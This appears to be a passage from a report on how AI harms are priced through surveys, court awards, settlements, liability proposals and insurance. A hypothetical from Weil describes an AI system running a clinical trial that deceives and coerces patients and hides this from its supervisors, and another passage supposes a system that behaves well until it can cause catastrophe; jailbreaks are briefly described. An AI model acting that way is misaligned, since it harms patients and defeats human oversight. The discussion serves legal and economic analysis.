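When harms are of different kinds, even their ranking can depend on whether people judge them separately or together. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 museum visitors in San Francisco about damage to coral reefs and about a rise in a type of cancer among the elderly. Those who saw the reefs first gave them an average importance of 3.78, and those who saw the cancer first gave it 3.24. When people rated the second problem, with both in view, the cancer scored 4.26 and the reefs 3.62. People seem to judge an isolated problem against others of its own type, and a threatened reef ranks higher among ecological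 problems than this cancer does among health problems. A regulator who compared separate surveys on AI and privacy, AI and fraud, and AI and medical errors could easily get the order wrong, so respondents need to see the harms side by side.

### Selling privacy and buying it back

Willingness to accept is usually higher than willingness to pay, often by more than differences in wealth can explain. Across many experiments the average ratio is a little over three, and for health and safety it is about five. The main explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain.

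In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested whether people value privacy differently when selling it than when buying it. They gave gift cards to women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. A $10 card was anonymous, while a $12 card came with a warning that the shopper's name would be linked to her purchases. Some shoppers received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, in effect selling their privacy for $2. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, in effect buying privacy for $2. In the first group, 52.1% kept the anonymous card, while 9.7% of the second group swapped for it. The starting card should have made no difference, because both groups had the same two options.

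Inattention does not explain the result, because 95.7% of a separate group chose the anonymous card when it was also the more valuable one. The stakes were small and the 349 participants were all women, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, the experiment makes it hard to believe that each shopper had a fixed price for her privacy that a better survey could have found.

An AI company that wants to train models on people's messages could present them with either version of this choice. It could train on every user's messages unless the user pays $2 for a private account. If users behaved like the shoppers, about one in ten would pay, and the company could claim that its users hardly care about privacy. If the company instead had to offer each user $2 for permission, about half would refuse. The "market value" of the data would therefore depend on who owned the right to it at the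 start.

### Arbitrary numbers and refusals to trade

An irrelevant number can also shift the price people put on a harm. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played an unpleasant noise to students through headphones. They asked some students whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. All the students then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, so their prices were consistent relative to one another even though the starting level was arbitrary.

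Economists found the same effect in contingent valuation. Interviewers used to open with a sum and move it up or down until the respondent stopped agreeing, but the opening sum influenced people's final answers, and the format lost favour. Sunstein and colleagues mention an experiment in which jurors' awards also varied with the amount the plaintiff demanded.

Some people object to being asked for a price at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues told participants about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying $1 million for a child's transplant and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, they thought better of him for deliberating longer.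 Participants objected to weighing a life against a sum of money, which Tetlock calls a taboo trade-off.

In a survey, people who object to pricing a harm may answer zero, demand an absurd sum or skip the question, and analysts often drop such answers as protests. Suppose 100 workers are asked what they would charge to let their employer's AI system read their private messages. Seventy name sums that average $200, and 30 refuse at any price. A reported value of $200 covers only the 70 who were willing to sell and leaves out those who minded most. A high price can also be a form of protest. Acquisti and colleagues report a suggestion by the marketing professor Shane Frederick that sellers of privacy name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale.

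### The case for asking anyway

According to the OECD, the economist Jerry Hausman concluded in 2012 that contingent valuation was "hopeless" and that having no number was better than using one it produced. The method has a better record than that for familiar goods. Researchers can test a survey by offering some people the same thing for real money. Boyle's foreword describes three such experiments with deer-hunting permits, in which the survey answers were off by 25%, 33% and 0%, and one with strawberries that found no significant difference. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, a meta-analysis, puts the average gap between hypothetical and real prices at 21%. It also finds that indirect methods, which include choice experiments, overstate real willingness to pay by more than direct questions do. This is evidence against the common belief that choice experiments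 are more reliable because they resemble shopping.

An error of 21% would be quite acceptable in the price of an AI harm, where other uncertainties are much larger. But the tests with real money provide little evidence about questions such as what people would pay to stop an algorithm from discriminating against strangers. Most people have never thought about that, whereas hunters know what a day's hunting is worth to them.

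Defenders also dispute the evidence about birds. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* argues that people are unlikely to be insensitive to scale in general, and points out that Exxon sponsored much of the critics' research. In 1997 Richard Carson, a leading defender of the method, reviewed 22 studies that had tested whether people would pay more for more of a good, and all but four found that they would. This shows that the bird study was not typical, but the test is easy to pass. The drinking-water survey would pass it even though its value per death fell by a factor of 150. A survey can therefore be useful for valuing one programme at its actual size, but its implied price per victim should not be scaled up to a much larger disaster.

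Better designs reduce some of the errors. Kahneman and colleagues report that people respond more to quantity when they see several quantities together, though still by less than economic theory requires. *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, which uses a survey about wetlands in Quebec, argues that the payment gap may arise partly from questions that give people no incentive to answer truthfully. For juries, Sunstein and colleagues suggest collecting punishment ratings and converting them to dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample's answers. In one case, where the whole sample's median award was $1 million, simulated juries missed that figure by $913,000 on average when they set awards in dollars and by $402,000 when they used ratings and the formula.

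The formula makes awards more predictable, but it does not show that $1 million was the right amount. The sample's median is itself based on dollar answers, and respondents would probably have given higher ones if they had first seen a larger number. Most of the reliable information in these studies is in the ratings. Someone has to choose a rate for converting them into dollars, and a regulator can defend an openly chosen rate better than a survey average presented as the public's price.

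### Few prices for AI harm so far

Few surveys, if any, have put a price on AI harm. Recent work with these methods mostly concerns the benefits of AI or people's views on how to regulate it. *LifeVal* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks, and compared the resulting ranking with measures such as household spending and the wages of people who do similar work. The match was only moderate (R² of about 0.4), even though people can easily imagine buying these services.

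*PRISM-X* (2026) used real transactions to find out what people would pay for a week's access to AI assistants. Each participant bid for several assistants, and the researchers picked one at random. Anyone who bid at least the cost of providing that assistant got access at cost, and everyone else bought nothing. Because bids determined whether participants bought access but not what they paid, their best strategy was to bid the most they would be willing to pay.

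*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents to choose between pairs of proposed regulations that differed in features such as whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. A survey of this type could price safety if each proposal also included a cost, such as an extra $50 a year in tax. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 specialists estimate how severe various AI risks would be over five years. Expert estimates can help rank risks, but they do not show what the people exposed to them would pay to avoid them.

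Some published figures for willingness to pay come from models rather than from asking people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI would be worth 70% or more of yearly consumption. That figure is what a benevolent planner would give up in the paper's model, so it follows from the model's assumptions.

Researchers could not ethically use real transactions to price most AI harms, because they would have to expose participants to actual deepfakes or dangerous medical advice. But they could price data this way, by offering people real money for their chat logs. The logs would be private by default for half the participants and available for training by default for the rest. The difference between the two groups' prices would show how much the default affected the price.

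## What courts and settlements have charged for AI harms

Courts base an award on what a particular person lost, not on what people would pay to avoid the harm. The award has several parts, some of which are easy to calculate and others that a jury more or less has to invent.

Lost earnings are among the easier parts of a damages claim to calculate. Suppose a warehouse robot crushes the hand of a 40-year-old who earned $60,000 a year and would have worked for another 25 years. The lost earnings total $1.5 million, but a lump sum paid today can earn interest, so economists discount the later years. At 3% a year, the loss is worth about $1.04 million now. The worker can also claim medical bills, including the likely cost of future care.

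Courts have no comparable method for pricing pain and suffering. Each side calls its experts, and the jury decides the amount. In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls most damages calculations "pretty black box". Some legislatures cap awards for pain and suffering. California's cap is $650,000 in 2026 when medical malpractice causes a death. The cap protects doctors and hospitals, so it probably would not apply if a family sued a software company over the same bad medical advice.

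If the robot kills the worker, his family can sue for wrongful death. The court subtracts from his lost pay what he would have spent on himself. If that was 30%, the family has lost about $731,000 of support. The family may also recover funeral costs, the value of his work around the house, and compensation for the loss of his companionship.

This sum is far below the US Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million, mainly because, as in the symptom checker case, it covers only the survivors' losses. In most US states nobody can sue for what a life was worth to the person who died, a rule Weil calls a "weird quirk" and would like to abolish. Awards also depend on how much financial support the survivors lost, which is almost none when a retired woman with no dependants dies. A developer that budgets for court awards therefore has less reason to protect the old and the poor than a regulator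 would want.

### A crash in Florida

Wrongful-death awards can be large. In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, bent down to pick up his phone. His car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and made it liable for about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

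The $43 million is Tesla's one-third share of the whole loss, which the jury valued at $129 million, with $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. A regulator would never value an injury above a death, but a court can, because Angulo survived to claim for his own pain. The $59 million is about four times the VSL. Florida lets parents recover for their own mental suffering when a child dies, and juries have no scale for converting that suffering into dollars. The mock jurors had a similar problem, since they agreed on how badly companies had behaved but not on dollar amounts.

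The 33% is the share of blame the jury assigned to Tesla, not an estimate of how much Autopilot raised the chance of the crash. The jury might have believed that the crash would not have happened without Autopilot. Under the rule that applied in this case, each party pays only for its own share of the fault. Some states instead let victims collect the full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed roughly three times as much in compensatory damages for the same conduct.

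Tesla appealed after the trial court let the award stand. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the limit under Florida law. They argued that excessive punitive awards hold back useful innovation. A cap of three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million, cutting the $200 million punitive award by more than a third. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would be $387 million, leaving the award unchanged.

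In a later crash, in 2023, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck. Tesla settled the wrongful-death suit shortly before trial, so no jury will set damages (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

### Chatbots and suicide

Settlement amounts have also gone undisclosed in the cases that worry the public most. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself. A federal judge let most of her claims go forward in May 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and those of families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the amounts.

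The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's part in his suicide, and seven more suits against the company followed in November. These complaints contain no figures either, because California forbids plaintiffs to state how much they want for a death or an injury. If such a case reaches a verdict, lost earnings will probably be a small share of the award, since a teenager rarely supports anyone. The rest depends on the state, so the same chatbot conversation could lead to very different awards. California judges tell juries to value only the loss of the child's love, company and support and to leave out the parents' grief, whereas a Florida jury can include it.

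Even a published settlement is an imperfect measure of harm, because the amount also depends on the family's chance of winning at trial and each side's legal costs. Suppose a family suing a company over a child's death has a 20% chance of winning $50 million, and a trial would cost each side $2 million. On average, the family would gain $8 million from a trial and the company would lose $12 million, so both prefer any settlement between those figures. If a ruling in another case raises the family's chance to 40%, the range rises to between $18 million and $22 million, even though the harm is the same.

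Settled cases also differ from tried ones. A company has most reason to settle when the evidence against it is damaging and would become public at trial. Verdicts come disproportionately from disputes where the two sides interpret the evidence differently. The average of known verdicts is therefore a poor estimate of what AI companies pay for a death, and nobody outside the companies can see enough of the settlements to correct it.

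### The price of a pirated book

The largest known payment for an AI harm is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers over pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on legally acquired books without permission, but he did not extend that protection to the books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The company settled before a trial on the piracy, and a second judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

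The case centered on statutory damages, which are sums set by law for each violation that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of the loss. US copyright law ordinarily sets them at $750 or more per work, with a ceiling of $150,000. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so a trial could in principle have cost Anthropic from $362 million to $72 billion. The settlement comes to about $3,100 a work. The judge noted that this was four times the $750 minimum, which is also the most common award, according to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Some authors objected that it was far below the ceiling. The judge replied that a verdict of many billions would have been risky for them too, because courts have repeatedly questioned whether huge statutory damages awards are constitutional.

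The owners of 91% of the works filed claims. In the week of 23 November they began to receive a first instalment of $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of what they are due, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. This implies a total of about $3,150 a work. By default, an author splits the money equally with any publisher that still holds the rights, which leaves the author about $1,575.

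In return, the authors released only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of their books up to 25 August 2025. They kept the right to sue over anything its models write and anything the company does in future. So $3,100 is a price for taking a book from a pirate library, not for training on the book or for the sales its author may lose to books written by AI.

The settlement is also far more than the direct loss. Buying one copy of each work at $20 would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million. Most of the settlement reflects what a jury might have awarded within the statutory range. Only works registered with the US Copyright Office in time qualified for payment, because the law limits statutory damages to those works. An author whose publisher forgot to register a book may have received nothing, despite suffering the same harm as a colleague who was paid. ABC News' *Judge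 approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) says that Anthropic wrongfully acquired millions of books, so the payments cover only a fraction of the copying.

### Two small awards

A court can put an exact price on an AI harm when the victim loses a definite sum of money. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the two fares, plus interest and fees that brought the total to C$812.02. The damages cover only his overpayment, not his time or the losses of anyone else who believed the chatbot but did not think a few hundred dollars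 worth a legal claim.

Courts have less evidence to work from when the loss is not financial. In *Bindl v Commission*, decided in January 2025, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to Thomas Bindl, a German man, after a European Commission website sent his internet address to Meta in the United States without the safeguards that EU law requires. No AI was involved, but AI companies also move personal data across borders, and few courts have priced that harm on its own. The court found that the transfer had left Bindl uncertain about what would happen to his data. It awarded the amount he had asked for, without deriving it from any measurement of that uncertainty. The sum is small, but a company that owed it to each of a million users would owe €400 million.

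Neither man would have a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. The victim must be a person, not a company, and must have suffered one of these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
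- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

A victim who has suffered one of these harms can be compensated for all the resulting financial loss, and for pain and suffering to the extent national law allows. Financial loss alone does not count, so the directive would not have helped Moffatt. Privacy violations and discrimination alone do not count either, so Bindl would still have had to rely on data protection law. If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but might get nothing if it could restore them from a free backup. If the agent deleted a small firm's customer records, the firm would have to sue under its contract or some other law.

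The directive does not set compensation amounts, but it removes some limits on them. Under the old rules, victims had to bear the first €500 of damage to property. Countries could also cap a manufacturer's total liability, at €70 million or more, for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. Removing the cap could matter a great deal for software, because a single faulty update can reach every copy of a product on the same day.

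### From a test score to a legal bill

Past awards can also help to forecast what a model might cost its owner. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests for AI models and found that 79% reduce safety to a rate of passes and failures. To show how such a rate could become a sum of money, they estimated the yearly copyright liability of a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. Their formula multiplies five factors:

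yearly liability = queries × share that are relevant attacks × failure rate × enforcement rate × loss per case

An attack here is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, used to obtain copyrighted text. The failure rate comes from HarmBench, a collection of such attacks. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, failed 0.6% of the time on copyright. The table shows the steps of the calculation.

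| Step | Assumption | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,000 users, 10 queries a day each | 3.65 million |
| Relevant attacks | 1% of queries | 36,500 |
| Attacks that succeed | 0.6% of attacks | 219 |
| Cases with legal consequences | 0.2% of successes | 0.44 |
| Liability | $31,591 per case | about $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power or half-power of ten and arrive at about $10,000. They present it as an illustration, and some of the inputs are very rough. The 1% is the share of about a million real conversations that were jailbreaks of any kind, used because nobody knows how many of those jailbreaks concern copyright. If only one in ten does, the liability from jailbreaks falls to a tenth, although ordinary users who ask for a paywalled article would add some liability.

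The enforcement rate of 0.2% is weaker still. It is the number of federal copyright suits filed in a year (3,944) divided by about two million takedown notices, the demands that copyright owners send to websites. The true chance of a lawsuit per violation is probably much lower for chatbots, because owners can rarely see what a chatbot wrote to one user, whereas they can find a pirated film on a website.

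The loss per case errs in the other direction and is too low. Yu and colleagues averaged the logarithms of 202 statutory awards from 2011 to 2020, which gives a typical award rather than the ordinary average. For awards of $1,000, $30,000 and $900,000, this method gives $30,000, while the ordinary average is about $310,000. Expected loss requires the ordinary average because the rare large awards make up most of the money. On the logarithmic scale, an award two standard deviations above the middle of the real data is about $2.9 million. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their ordinary average is about $400,000, and the service's yearly liability is about $175,000 instead of $14,000.

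The calculation is more useful for comparisons. If a new version of the model fails half as often on the same attacks, and nothing else changes, the expected bill halves, whatever the values of the other factors. But the calculation adds up separate small cases, whereas Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement came from one lawsuit covering nearly half a million works. The suit concerned how the company obtained its training data, which no test of a model's answers would have revealed.

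### Damages for a disaster that did not happen

Liability deters less when a harm is larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets releases a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $100 million, but the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $1 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk, even though society would be $99 million better off in expectation. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

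Weil proposes charging for the disaster when a smaller accident reveals the risk. Suppose the flaw that creates the 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe also creates a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that the developer can pay for. If that accident happens, the court divides the $100 million expected loss that the developer imposes on others by 1/100 and adds the result, $10 billion, to the damages. Over many such releases, the developer would pay an average of $100 million per release, which equals the expected loss. The maker of the symptom checker paid $40 million for each death traced to it because three others went untraced, and Weil applies the same reasoning to harms that never occurred.

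Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes a hypothetical accident that warns of something worse. An AI system running a clinical trial for a risky new drug cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

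Not every injury reveals the same danger, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a fuller formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the total expected harm that would be too large to compensate, judged by what a reasonable developer would have known at the time of release. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the system's total expected harm that courts could compensate. EP is an elasticity that measures how much the precautions that would have reduced this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this elasticity over all compensable harms.

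Suppose N is $2 billion and a system is certain to cause $10 million of payable harm, half of it by deceiving patients and half by ordinary dosing errors. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors, the average elasticity is 0.6. The deceived patients then share $2 billion × 1/2 × 1/0.6, or about $1.67 billion, and the others share about $333 million. The developer has the strongest reason to prevent deception because it pays most for the failure most closely tied to catastrophic risk.

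The example treats the payable harm as certain. When it is uncertain, the formula works only if CT is an expected value. If a $10 million accident has a 1% chance of happening, CT is $100,000, CP/CT is 100, and a catastrophic risk worth $100 million produces the same $10 billion award as before. Yet Weil also writes that estimating CT means finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million, the award is $100 million, and the developer's expected bill is only $1 million. The clinical trial example has the same gap because it charges the full $2 billion once without adjusting for the chance that no patient would have been harmed. Weil's stated aim is for developers to expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause, which requires treating CT as an expected value.

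### Objections to the proposal

Large punitive awards can bankrupt a company, just as disasters can. The developer with $5 billion in assets could pay only half of a $10 billion award. Its expected payment would be $50 million, which is half of what it should be but a hundred times the $500,000 it would face without the proposal. Charging developers for a less rare event instead of a very rare one therefore restores much of the lost incentive. To restore more, Weil would have legislatures require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems.

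American law is a harder obstacle, because punitive damages ordinarily require malice or recklessness, and a developer could cause the clinical trial disaster without either. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on injuries that did not happen. The US Supreme Court has also held that the constitution limits their size. In 2003 it said that few awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be acceptable, and the award in the clinical trial example is 200 times the compensatory damages. Weil replies that some courts have allowed high multiples, and that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, and he thinks legislation is the more likely route. But a legislature cannot remove a constitutional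 limit, so the largest awards would probably not survive an appeal unless the Supreme Court accepts his deterrence argument.

Experts disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a tenfold change in the estimate changes N tenfold. Weil reasonably replies that any policy to reduce the risk relies on some estimate of it, even if unstated, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. He suggests that testers estimate, for each route to disaster, whether a model could take it and how likely it would be to do so. The sum over the routes examined would give a lower bound for N. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula, in which the award rises steeply with the number of warning signs present from a checklist. Weil considers it arbitrary and doubts that it would limit a jury's discretion much, because many of the signs are matters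 of degree.

He is less worried about erratic juries. In the AXRP interview he argues that developers respond to the award they expect, so random errors do little harm if they are unbiased. This would be true if companies could always pay. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to set it at $1 billion or $7 billion. A developer with only $5 billion will pay either $1 billion or $5 billion, an average of $3 billion. Bankruptcy limits what developers pay when awards are too high, but they still get the full benefit when awards are too low. Unpredictable awards therefore weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm even when juries are right on average.

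The proposal also works only if small accidents come before a catastrophe. A system that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe would never lead to a case in which damages could be paid, and Weil concedes that his scheme would then fail. A developer might also learn to prevent the visible accidents without making the catastrophe less likely. The elasticities in the formula are meant to guard against this, but they are the hardest numbers in it to estimate. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give liability an important but secondary role in governing advanced AI. Weil wants it at the centre, partly because regulators would need much of the same information before any system had failed. Even so, a jury could probably use his formula to compare two failures of one system more confidently than to set either award.

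### Harms without a plaintiff

Some harms never reach a court because no one person loses enough to sue. Suppose a biased hiring tool costs each of a million applicants $30 in expected pay. The harm totals $30 million, but nobody hires a lawyer over $30, and most applicants will never know they lost anything. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can help. But people typically claim only about 10% of the shares available, according to the Authors Guild, compared with 91% for the pirated books. Those authors had a list of works, a fixed sum per work and a trade association to tell them about the settlement.

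Other harms have victims but no legal claim. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election. Every voter is slightly worse off, but none has an injury that a court is likely to recognise. He also describes a developer that publishes details of its model, which helps its rivals catch up. The leading company then hurries and takes less care, and its next system hurts someone. The injured person could perhaps sue the company that hurried, but the publication that led it to hurry is too distant a cause for a court to award damages. Government agencies that use AI are often immune from lawsuits.

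## What insurers charge for AI risk and what they exclude

An insurer that sets its price too low loses its own money. Its premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + risk load

The expected loss covers only claims on the policy, and expenses include selling policies and investigating claims. The risk load pays for uncertainty and for the capital the insurer keeps for bad years. For AI, the risk load can be far larger than the other two parts of the premium, because many customers may depend on the same model.

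### Two thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 2,000 policies to companies that use AI agents, and each company has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects 20 claims a year, totaling $20 million. If the failures are independent, annual claims will typically differ from that average by about $4.5 million (the standard deviation, $1 million × √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99)), and they will exceed $32 million in fewer than one year in 200.

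Now suppose that all 2,000 companies use one model and can fail only together, through a defect that has a 1% chance of appearing each year. The expected loss is still $20 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $2 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The standard deviation rises to about $199 million. Losses that strike many insured parties at once because of a shared cause are called correlated losses.

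Regulators typically require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. With independent failures, the insurer needs about $12 million on top of the expected loss. With the shared model, it needs $1.98 billion. If investors want 10% a year for putting that capital at risk, and expenses are $3,000 a policy, the premiums look like this:

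| Per policy | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expenses | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Risk load | $600 | $99,000 |
| Premium | $13,600 | $112,000 |

Few companies would pay $112,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the second market would probably not exist, even though the expected harm is the same in both.

A capital rule like this can also miss a shared failure. Suppose each company has a 0.9% chance of failing alone, and there is a 0.1% chance that a defect hits them all. The expected loss is again about $20 million. But the defect is a one-in-1,000-year event, so the one-in-200-year loss is only about $30 million. An insurer that held just the required capital could charge close to $13,600, but it would go bankrupt if the defect appeared.

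### Estimating losses with little history

Insurers usually estimate expected loss from past claims, but there are few for AI. Trout and 36 co-authors, who include insurers and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, propose multiplying the cost of an incident by its probability per use and by the number of uses. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 2 million conversations a year. If tests find one mistake in every 100,000 conversations, the shop can expect 20 mistakes a year. At an average of $5,000 per mistake, the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

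Insurers can estimate the cost of an incident from similar accidents that didn't involve AI, since a data breach costs much the same whoever caused it. Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability with tests that simulate the agent's normal work. They would also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, to find out how bad a failure could get. Unlike an industry average, tests can distinguish between two products built on the same model. They also measure the current system, while past claims go out of date quickly because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to the paper.

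The method has the same gap as the copyright estimate by Yu and colleagues. A test counts mistakes, but an insurer also has to know how many will lead to a claim. If only one in ten does, the shop's expected loss falls to $10,000.

The premium can also reflect precautions. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Trout and colleagues want similar discounts for AI safeguards, followed by an extra charge for correlated losses. They call that charge the most uncertain part of the premium, and they consider the risk of correlated losses from AI low at present or manageable through exclusions. But exclusions protect only the insurer, since customers still bear the loss. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the risk could grow quickly as businesses rely on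 those models for more important work.

### Six tests of whether a risk is insurable

Insurers have long used checklists to decide which risks they can cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses a well-known list from 1982 into six criteria. The table shows the paper's scores for three AI risks. Hallucination means a model presents false information as fact.

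| Criterion | Requirement | Hallucination | Staff using AI without approval | Failure of a widely shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | The loss is accidental | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Assessability | The insurer can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Independence | Clients do not all suffer it together | Met | Met | Failed |
| Bounded loss | The largest possible loss has a limit | Met | Partly met | Failed |
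| Affordability | Some premium suits both sides | Met | Partly met | Failed |
| No intent or moral hazard | The client does not cause the loss on purpose or take less care once insured | Met | Failed | Met |

Leung and colleagues score hallucination generously. They treat the loss as bounded partly because a policy has a maximum payout. That maximum limits the insurer's loss, but a false diagnosis can do far more harm than a policy pays for.

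The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, was more pessimistic in October 2025. It judged generative AI as a whole against nine criteria and found that the technology failed three, strained five and passed one. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, relies heavily on this assessment. It consistently lists the maximum possible loss and insurers' lack of information as two of the three failures, but gives the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another.

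CSIS argues that AI losses have no stable average. It lists four sums that it attributes to AI systems generating false content: Air Canada's C$812 payment, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The Anthropic settlement does not belong on the list, because it concerned pirated books. The Google figure is what a plaintiff demanded, and the Arup loss came from criminals who used AI to deceive. An insurer could price fraud, defamation and piracy separately, as it already does for fire and theft. But losses from hallucination alone could range from a few hundred dollars to many millions, and insurers have too few claims to estimate a typical loss.

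### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues also examined what insurers offer by comparing 55 threats, such as hallucination and deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items: 14 products that offer AI cover, six older types of policy that might apply, and six sets of exclusions. The threats came mainly from catalogues kept by security specialists. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using AI models to help find sources. When they could not settle a disagreement, they chose the more cautious code.

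| Position | Combinations | Share of all | Share where insurers take a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| Not addressed, or too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | |

These figures describe what insurers say in public, not what their contracts would pay. If an insurer mentions hallucination on a product's web page, Leung and colleagues count it as covered, even though the contract may contain conditions that rule out most claims. They therefore call their count of covered combinations an upper bound. They also count exclusions narrowly, giving the standard exclusion for generative AI only three entries, though its wording could apply to many more threats.

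The totals also give a small specialist product the same weight as a type of policy that most large companies buy. The Geneva Association published a different grid, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, which compares 14 AI risks with the eight main types of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, cover was available for 13, limited for nine and excluded for 90. A company can therefore find cover for many AI risks from specialist insurers, but can expect little from its ordinary policies.

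None of the products protects insurers against the claims that would arrive together if one model failed across many of their clients. Some existing policies might cover a single client's claim after such a failure, although their wording leaves this unclear.

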